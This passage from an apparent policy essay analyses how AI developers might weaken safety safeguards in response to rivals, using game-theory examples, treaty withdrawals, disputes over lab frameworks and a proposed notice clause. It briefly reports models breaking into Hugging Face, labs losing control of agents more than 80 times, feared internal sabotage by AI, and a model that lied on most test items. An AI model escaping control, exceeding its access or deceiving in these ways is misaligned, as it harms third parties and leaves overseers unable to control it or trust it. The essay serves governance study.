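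By waiting, Birch gives up 2 a month for two months, which is worth 2(1 + δ), where δ is again the monthly discount factor. In return it has a chance *p* of getting 3 a month instead of 1 from the third month on, and that difference is worth 2δ²/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good if *p* × 2δ²/(1 − δ) ≥ 2(1 + δ), which simplifies to

*p* ≥ 1/δ² − 1

| Birch's monthly discount factor | Chance of repair that Birch needs to see before it will wait |
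|---|---|
| 0.96 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.7 | It won't wait even if repair is certain |

If Birch is patient, it waits unless it thinks Cedar's repair is almost hopeless. An impatient developer, with a factor of 0.7, would have dropped its filter even without Alder's announcement. The notice causes harm when a developer's patience falls between these extremes. With a factor of 0.8 and rivals that need three months to respond, Birch would have kept its filter without the announcement, but after hearing it, Birch drops the filter unless it thinks Cedar will probably finish in time.

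The remedy is to make everyone give the same notice. If Birch also has to wait 60 days, it can't remove its filter before Alder does. If Birch's period is only 30 days, it still gets a month at 5. A company that volunteers to give notice alone is therefore taking a risk that a law covering all developers would remove, which makes it harder to rely on one careful developer to set an example.

### What a rival could repair in 30, 60 or 90 days

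OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the best public evidence of how quickly a developer can add protections. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each project before letting it resume.

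For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models it intended to release. It used the time to attack its own research environments to find weaknesses, strengthen those environments and extend its monitoring, which it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. By 18 August, it required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at or above a set capability level used tools.

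Putting safeguards in place for Astra took longer. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical abilities in cyberattacks, and that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move into more secure environments, and the largest planned training run was still on hold.

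So a rich company in a hurry can greatly extend its monitoring in two weeks, but may need well over a month to rebuild the environments in which its models run. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the quality of the new protections was hard to judge because OpenAI hadn't yet published a full technical account of the break-in.

The pause is weaker evidence about notice because OpenAI was reacting to what its own models had done and might do, and no rival had threatened to relax safeguards. A company alarmed by its own models will probably work faster than one accused by a competitor. OpenAI could also simply stop the research projects it was repairing, whereas Cedar has paying customers using the model that needs the filter.

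Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not immediately pause either. It said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but Cedar could give the same answer to Alder's notice, and outsiders would need some way to check it.

The table gives rough guesses for a company with plenty of money and staff.

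| Time available | What Cedar could probably do | What would probably take longer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Switch a filter back on, limit risky features to customers it has verified, or extend monitoring it already has | Build a good filter from nothing |
| 60 days | Build a new filter, test it against attacks and let outsiders try it | Move all its research into secure environments |
| 90 days | Rebuild the environments for its riskiest research | Protect its model weights against a determined government |

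Within an hour, Cedar could also take the crude step of suspending sales of the model until the filter is ready. Alder should accept this as a repair, since people would no longer have access to the model to misuse it. Losing sales would also encourage Cedar to finish the filter quickly.

A notice period can't give Cedar a chance to undo its release if it has published the model's weights for anyone to download. People can remove a filter from their own copy, and Cedar can't recall the copies. Notice would still let outsiders check Alder's reasons and prepare for the change.

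### What happened when countries gave notice

Many treaties make a country wait before it leaves. In the four cases below, one or more governments announced that they would stop observing limits on weapons or nuclear technology, and others had time to change their minds.

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found signs of undeclared plutonium, and North Korea had refused them access to two sites. During the notice period, the UN Security Council called on North Korea to comply. In June, North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. By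 North Korea's later count, one day of the notice period remained.

The suspension didn't bring North Korea back into compliance. The country allowed only limited inspections, and in May 1994 it unloaded fuel from a reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out the reactor's history. Under a deal that October, North Korea froze its known plutonium facilities in return for energy aid, including two modern reactors. The freeze lasted until December 2002, when North Korea cut the inspectors' seals and ordered them out.

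On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next day. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* explains that North Korea argued it had already served all but the last day of its notice in 1993. The treaty's members never issued an agreed statement on whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

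Notice and the talks that followed may have delayed North Korea's exit by nine and a half years. But the case also exposes a gap that a rule for AI developers could easily close. If Alder gives 60 days' notice and cancels on day 59, it should have to start again from day 1 next time. Otherwise it could wait years and then relax its safeguards with one day's notice.

The United States warned Russia before giving formal notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries from having land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the treaty. On 4 December 2018 it said it would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) cites press reports that the United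 States had planned to give notice that day but waited because Angela Merkel and other European leaders asked for more time.

Russia spent the 60 days denying that it had anything to correct. At a meeting on 15 January it offered to display the missile, but American officials replied that looking at a missile wouldn't show how far it could fly and that Russia had to destroy the system. Meanwhile, Western officials said Russia had deployed more of the missiles, bringing the total to four battalions, according to CSIS's *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations*.

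On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the INF Treaty. It suspended its obligations the same day, and Russia responded by suspending its participation. The treaty was still formally in force, but neither government was treating it as binding. In March the Pentagon announced that it would test a new cruise missile in August, just after the withdrawal took effect on the 2nd. Alder's notice would be equally ineffective if it could suspend its filter on the day the notice began.

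Russian compliance might not have saved the treaty, because President Trump had also complained that it didn't bind China. Similarly, if Alder blames Cedar's missing filter but is also responding to a third company, Cedar has little incentive to put a filter in place.

After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions, Iran gave notice in steps. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would no longer observe limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. Atlantic Council's *Iran withdraws from certain aspects of the nuclear agreement* reports that Iran gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect its oil and banking from the sanctions, or it would go further.

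The Europeans couldn't give Iran what it had asked for. The European Union had already forbidden its companies to comply with the sanctions, but dozens of them announced plans to leave Iran or dropped plans to go there, according to Iran Watch's *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal*. On 20 May, with most of the 60 days left, Iran quadrupled its capacity to produce enriched uranium. It abandoned limits on enrichment levels in July, on centrifuge research in September and on its underground plant at Fordow in November. In January 2020 it announced a fifth step, which ended the limit on the number of centrifuges.

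Here Iran gave its ultimatum to countries other than the one that had caused the problem. An AI developer might make the same mistake by giving notice because of Cedar and then asking Birch to fix it. Iran's method did have one merit, which was that Iran described its steps as reversible and gave the other side another chance with each deadline. Alder could likewise remove part of its filter after 60 days and the rest after 120.

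The 2025 withdrawals from the landmine ban look most like a cascade. Stohl's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* records that ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in March that their countries would leave the treaty, and that Finland followed on 1 April. The three Baltic states submitted their formal notices on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the notice periods largely overlapped.

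Other members had plenty of time to object, and at least 22 of them appealed to the five countries, as did the UN secretary-general, the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). All five left anyway, between 27 December and 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that this was the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

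The five countries said they were leaving because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Russia had never joined the treaty and wasn't going to withdraw its army to stop Finland from buying mines. Because the five shared a reason, it is also hard to tell how far they encouraged one another to leave. Each might have left alone, though acting together presumably made leaving less embarrassing.

In all four cases, the country that provoked the notice failed to fully repair the problem before the notice expired. These cases are a hard test, because adding a filter is much easier than resolving disputes over invasions, sanctions and nuclear weapons. But AI developers could face similar obstacles. Cedar might deny doing anything wrong, or Alder might demand something that Cedar couldn't provide.

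### How often countries change their minds

Leaving an international organization is usually less dramatic, and countries back down more often. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, by the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. It reports that, by some calculations, countries don't carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. Vabulas put the figure at 80% in an interview with Khan, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*. Half of the countries that do leave eventually come back.

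Many of these threats to withdraw are attempts to bargain. According to an article for the political science site Good Authority, countries use two-thirds of withdrawals to try to negotiate change. They do win reforms this way, but leaving rarely produces deep reforms by itself.

The best example of notice leading others to change course is a dispute over postal rates. In October 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union in a year unless the organization let countries set their own rates for small packets from abroad. American sellers had long complained that the existing rates favored foreign merchants. The members agreed to new rates in September 2019, about three weeks before the deadline, and the United States stayed. Program on Negotiation's *Successes & Messes* attributes the agreement to a believable threat combined with serious talks, though experts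 expected shipping to become more expensive worldwide.

The high rate of reversal is less encouraging than it sounds because it covers threats of all kinds, including remarks that a leader never followed up with a formal notice. A leader who has given formal notice is presumably more serious. The figures don't include the share of formal notices that countries later cancelled, which would matter most for a notice rule.

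Countries that threaten to leave also aren't a random sample. Suppose 80 out of 100 want better terms and will stay if they get some, while the other 20 will leave regardless. If the talks take a month, 80 countries will stay whether the waiting period lasts two months or a year. The 80% would then reflect what those countries wanted rather than any effect of the wait. Vabulas told Khan that countries that actually leave are often trying to escape accountability. She gave the example of Burundi, which left the International Criminal Court in 2017 after the court had begun to investigate abuses there, and which a longer wait wouldn't have made more willing to stay.

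Governments that secretly break a treaty don't appear in these figures. Russia developed its missile without giving notice that it would leave the INF Treaty. If AI developers could choose whether to give notice, those that did would probably be the ones most open to persuasion, and their record would make notice look more effective than it is. A compulsory rule would also cover the more stubborn developers, so a smaller share of those giving notice would change course.

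One case avoids much of this problem. The United States gave notice in July 2020 that it would leave the World Health Organization a year later. Joe Biden won the election in November and cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, though the United States has since left. With 60 days' notice, it would have been out by September 2020. The wait clearly mattered because it gave a new government time to take over, and the organization didn't have to offer any concessions. A company rarely replaces its leaders within 60 days, so this is less likely to help Alder.

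Withdrawals from international organizations seldom seem to spread between countries. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most involve one country with one complaint, but that others are more likely to leave after a powerful member does. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by the end of 2017. Several may have shared the same complaint, so Britain's departure wasn't necessarily the cause. Still, the finding about powerful members suggests that notice from a leading AI developer deserves more attention than notice from a small one.

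Their earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that one departure didn't make an organization more likely to collapse, but that the risk rose as a larger share of members left. The effect is stronger in the stag hunt, where a single departure can make restraint pointless for everyone else.

The rate at which states return to international organizations they have left is much less reassuring for AI than for diplomacy, because a return can take decades. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in the 1980s and came back in 2003. If an AI developer took 20 years to restore a filter, the period when the filter was needed would probably have passed.

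### Warning a rival privately first

Public notice can make it harder for Cedar to strengthen its safeguards. If Cedar adds a filter three weeks after Alder has accused it of recklessness, customers and courts may take that as an admission, so Cedar's managers may prefer to insist that their model was always safe.

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) analyzes this problem in international crises. Earlier models had suggested that leaders must make their threats public, because a private threat doesn't commit them to act. Kurizaki's model also includes a domestic audience in the country receiving the threat. In this model, a private threat is less believable, but the threatened country's leaders can give in without being punished at home, so it can be just as effective as a public threat that everyone believes.

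In an invented example, Alder warns that it will drop its filter unless Cedar adds one. Cedar would lose 3 if Alder dropped its filter, and 1 by adding its own. If the warning is public, Cedar fully believes it, but would lose another 2.5 from the embarrassment of giving in publicly. Cedar refuses, because it would lose 3.5 by giving in and 3 by refusing. If the warning is private, Cedar thinks it is only 50% likely to be serious, so its expected loss from ignoring it is 1.5. Cedar gives in, because it would lose only 1 by adding the filter quietly.

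If Cedar thought the private warning only 30% likely to be serious, its expected loss would be 0.9 and it would ignore Alder. If the loss from public embarrassment were only 1, the public notice would work well. Private warnings are most useful with a rival that is proud but takes Alder seriously. Alder can make the private warning more credible by showing Cedar the finished public notice, with the test results and a publication date.

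A private warning also avoids frightening Birch. If Cedar repairs its model before Alder says anything publicly, Birch never has to decide whether to drop its filter first. The benefit disappears if the warning leaks, because Birch might then assume the other two had made a deal.

The historical record on private pressure isn't very reassuring. Before the United States suspended the INF Treaty, nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed to persuade Russia to change course, according to the White House. But the known cases are a biased sample, even more so for private warnings than for public ones. Successful private warnings can stay secret, so nobody knows how many missiles or unsafe AI features have been withdrawn because of them.

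Secrecy between competitors is dangerous because Alder might offer to keep quiet about Cedar's missing filter in return for a favor, or the two might agree to weaken their safeguards together. Competition law is another reason to keep the exchange narrow. Alder should tell Cedar what it found and when it will publish, but shouldn't negotiate over what either company will do afterwards.

A workable arrangement would give Cedar 14 days' private warning, then the full 60 days of public notice if it hadn't repaired its model. The private days shouldn't count toward the 60, because Birch, customers and testers wouldn't yet know about the warning. Alder should send a regulator a copy of the warning on the same day, which would make it harder to bargain over the warning or fabricate one later. If the public is already in danger, the regulator should be able to cut the 14 days short. Alder should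 also skip the private stage if journalists have already reported that Cedar's model has no filter, because a private warning could no longer spare Cedar embarrassment.

If Cedar adds a filter within the 14 days, Alder keeps its own filter and publishes nothing. The regulator could release a short account a year later, without naming either company, so that people could count the warnings that worked.

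## Weakening safeguards without announcing it

Warnings, notice periods and outside checks all depend on Alder telling someone that it plans to relax a safeguard. Alder's incentive to keep quiet grows with the burden of relaxing a safeguard openly.

Let *D* be what it costs Alder to declare a relaxation, *q* the chance that outsiders discover one it didn't declare, and *H* the penalty for having hidden it. Alder does better to hide the change if

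*D* > *qH*

Suppose an AI developer, Alder, would lose 4 units by declaring that it is relaxing a safeguard: 1 from writing the justification, 2 from gains forgone during the notice period and 1 from criticism. If Alder says nothing, outsiders have a 25% chance of finding out, in which case it would lose 20. Its expected loss from hiding the change is 5, so it declares. If legislators double the notice period, the loss from declaring rises to 6, so Alder hides the change instead.

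If Alder's gain from dropping its filter is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the longer notice period lowers the chance that it drops the filter from 60% to 50%. But Alder now keeps every relaxation secret instead of declaring it, and outsiders never learn of three quarters of them. Alder would go back to declaring its relaxations only if the penalty rose above 24 or the chance of discovery above 30%.

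That chance depends heavily on the safeguard. If testers have an 80% chance of noticing a weaker filter, a penalty of 7.5 is enough to match a declaration cost of 6. If outsiders have a 5% chance of learning that Alder has weakened the protection of its model weights, the penalty has to be 120.

Secrecy does have one advantage for the public, since a hidden relaxation can't start a cascade until Birch learns of it. But Birch will then have to wonder what else its rivals are hiding, and in the stag hunt, that doubt may be enough to make Birch drop its own safeguards.

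### Rewriting the framework

A developer can rewrite its framework without showing that a rival did anything, as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 illustrates. OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite is a less clear example. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards.

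The same rewrite removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, which was more clearly a relaxation. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through product rules and investigations. It listed the change in a public log, so critics could at least find and dispute it.

Rewrites of this kind have become common. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the July AI Safety Index, in which outside reviewers grade developers. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

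Still, a developer can be honest about loosening a rule when it rewrites its policy. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. It argued that the short interval had led to rushed tests. The extension looks less suspicious because Anthropic itself revealed the missed deadline, which outsiders would probably never have noticed and an evasive company would have left out.

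### Narrowing a definition

Anthropic's change in May 2025 is harder to judge. It concerned the ASL-3 Security Standard, which set out the protection against theft that the company's policy then required for models able to give serious help with biological or chemical weapons. When version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, the standard no longer required protection against insiders who were sophisticated or working for a foreign state.

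"Sophisticated" covered any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights, so the term referred more to access than to skill. Outsiders don't know how many people this included, though Anthropic described the number who might be capable of theft as relatively small.

Anthropic's reason on weapons was that users getting around the filters were a bigger danger than theft of the model's weights. It had a separate fear about automated AI research, that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

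Both reasons can be challenged. A thief could publish the weights and give everyone a copy without safeguards at once, and a reckless developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

The timing also attracted suspicion, because Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, on 22 May, eight days after the change. The company may have discovered that it couldn't meet the old standard in time, or staff may have realized that part of the standard was badly designed when they prepared to apply it for the first time. Anthropic says it adopted the protections before it was sure the model needed them, which doesn't fit well with a company trying to avoid demanding safeguards.

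The public evidence doesn't settle the question. Anthropic logged the change and explained why the narrower standard was adequate, but didn't say why it made the change that week. With 30 days' notice, the old standard would have applied until 13 June. Anthropic would have had to meet that standard at launch, postpone the model or admit that it couldn't comply.

A later change looks more like honest revision. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified when it would consider automation to have dramatically accelerated AI research. It said the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This could delay the strictest measures, but Anthropic stated the awkward case explicitly and justified it by saying that a steady trend might well continue without accelerating.

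### Counting a rival's risk in an ordinary decision

OpenAI could take a rival's conduct into account without invoking its competitor-conditional clause. Under section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of the safeguards on rival models.

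Suppose Alder has the same rule. Before Cedar's release, Alder's panel accepted a filter that let 10 dangerous requests a year succeed. After the release, removing the filter would add only 10 successes a year, because most of the people it stops can use Cedar's model instead. The panel could decide that adding 10 successes is as acceptable as the earlier total of 10, and approve a model with no filter.

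Section 4.2 has none of section 4.3's conditions, so OpenAI wouldn't have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, including any decisive context, but it can summarize or redact what it publishes. If the panel treated the rival's model as one factor among several, OpenAI might not mention it.

The panel can legitimately consider rivals, since it would misjudge the risk if it ignored them. But if it would have demanded stronger safeguards without the rival's model, OpenAI has made the kind of adjustment that section 4.3 was written for and should follow that section's conditions. Outsiders can't tell what the panel would have demanded without seeing its records.

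### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also leave a rule unchanged but interpret it loosely. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. If that was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore also California's SB 53.

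*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as "confident in our compliance" with the law, SB 53. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were required only for models that could also operate independently for long periods. Its tests hadn't shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

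OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. In a table, the framework describes one danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition, and under it the safeguards are required before large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

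OpenAI did explain its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. But if it knew the wording was unclear, it could have corrected the framework before the release, when people could still have objected.

On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published the framework it wrote for regulators. The framework defines levels of danger for cyberattacks but doesn't list particular safeguards for each level. This would make a complaint like the Midas Project's harder to bring, because it is difficult to prove that "appropriate" safeguards are missing.

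Anthropic had already separated its legal document from its voluntary policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the legal framework as much thinner than the voluntary one, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. A company can have an honest reason to keep two documents, since it would probably make fewer voluntary promises if it could be sued over every one. Moving a specific promise out of the legal document after being accused of breaking it looks more like evasion.

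### Changing practice first

Alder can avoid disputes about wording by installing a worse filter and leaving its framework unchanged. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague", and a worse filter might meet such a standard as easily as the old one. Anthropic can generally report such changes after making them, and it decides which ones are noteworthy.

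SB 53 leaves similar room for judgment because it requires a justification for "material" changes but doesn't define "material". At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the governance framework. Its lawyers could honestly judge each of five small changes immaterial, even if together they amounted to a large one.

One of two disputes Gallagher reports concerns Google's 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but Google said its evaluations of the older model applied. It later said it had also run additional ones.

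A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been using that model. If so, users had a new model for seven days before Google disclosed it. Google may still have tested the model properly, in which case it weakened its disclosure but not its safeguards.

xAI's case is harder to defend. In August 2025 its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It had only just written the limit, so this exception can hardly have been a lesson from experience.

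### Who notices

Automated trackers can alert people to edits in published text within hours, but they can't detect whether a filter has got worse. ConductAtlas (2026) flagged a July change to OpenAI's governance framework page that turned out to involve only formatting. In August, it recorded that newer material had replaced the Preparedness Framework among the main resources on OpenAI's safety page, but that doesn't show that OpenAI weakened anything.

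The Midas Project found the problems at OpenAI, Google and xAI by comparing what the companies released with what they had promised. It relies mostly on what companies publish, so it would find fewer problems at a developer that published vaguer promises and fewer test results.

Employees can see much more. However, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people familiar with the company's training told reporters that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with its evaluation data. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and updates its board on those reports every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board but can choose whether to tell the public.

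In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed guaranteed access to its full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Those are sensible reasons, but fewer people can now notice when the company's practices no longer match the full report.

Outside evaluators can fill part of this gap, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. That reviewer might notice a late report but isn't responsible for judging whether the safeguards it describes are adequate.

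Sometimes a victim is the first to notice. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

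Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a developer that misdescribes its safeguards may face more than SB 53's fines. However, the state had to use subpoenas to seek evidence. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes one served in September, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages.

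### A model clause

The clause below combines the earlier proposals on evidence, notice and emergencies with a penalty for weakening safeguards without announcing it. Legislators could put it in a law, or a developer could include it in a contract that someone else can enforce.

1. Scope: The clause covers any change to a document, definition, interpretation or practice that weakens a safeguard or the standard for current or future models. It also covers changes to the clause itself.
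2. Trigger: The developer may rely on a rival's conduct only if an outside tester confirms that the rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This applies whenever the rival's conduct affects which safeguards the developer requires.
3. Justification: The developer publishes its evidence, the size of the change, why a smaller one wouldn't do, and when and why it first considered the change. An outside evaluator reads anything it withholds.
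4. Notice: The developer waits 60 days after publishing its justification. It may wait 14 days if agreed tests show that all its changes over the past year let through fewer than 5 additional dangerous requests in 100. It gives details that would help attackers only to a regulator. If it cancels a notice, it starts again from day 1 next time.
5. Emergency: The developer may act immediately to prevent serious harm, but must publish its reasons within two days. It restores the safeguard after 14 days unless it has completed the normal notice period. An outside reviewer decides whether the emergency was real.
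6. Expiry: The relaxation ends after six months, or 14 days after the rival repairs its safeguards, unless the developer has completed a new notice with a new justification.
7. Silence: A developer that relaxes a safeguard without notice must restore it and pay a penalty from a deposit. The penalty is at least what the developer saved by staying silent, divided by the estimated chance of discovery for that type of safeguard. A developer that reports itself before anyone asks pays back only what it saved.

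| Route | What the clause would change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the framework | The developer owes the same reasons and notice as for any other relaxation | It can still abandon a promise after 60 days |
| Moving promises out of the legal document | The move counts as a relaxation if it weakens the legal standard | A developer that never made a specific promise has nothing to move |
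| Narrowing a definition | Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 July, after the launch | People may disagree about whether a definition became narrower or just clearer |
| Reading a rule generously | OpenAI would have had to publish a weaker reading 60 days before relying on it | It could say that it had always read the rule that way |
| Counting a rival's risk in an ordinary decision | The developer must meet the trigger condition if the rival made a difference | The panel's records may not mention the rival |
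| Changing practice and reporting later | The developer must report before the change | Outsiders may never notice weaker monitoring or protection of model weights |
| Calling a change immaterial | Small changes count toward a yearly total | Developers and testers may disagree about which requests belong in the test |

The clause is weakest where it depends on outsiders knowing what happened inside the company. An embedded evaluator with access to the panel's discussions and the monitoring logs would help, but people can agree on a reason in an unrecorded conversation. For safeguards that are hard to check, an effective penalty may need to be larger than any deposit a developer would accept. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to be 20 times what the developer saves in order to deter it.

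The clause also doesn't cover safeguards that fail without anyone deciding to weaken them. If OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is right, the company didn't know its controls were failing, so it couldn't have given notice.
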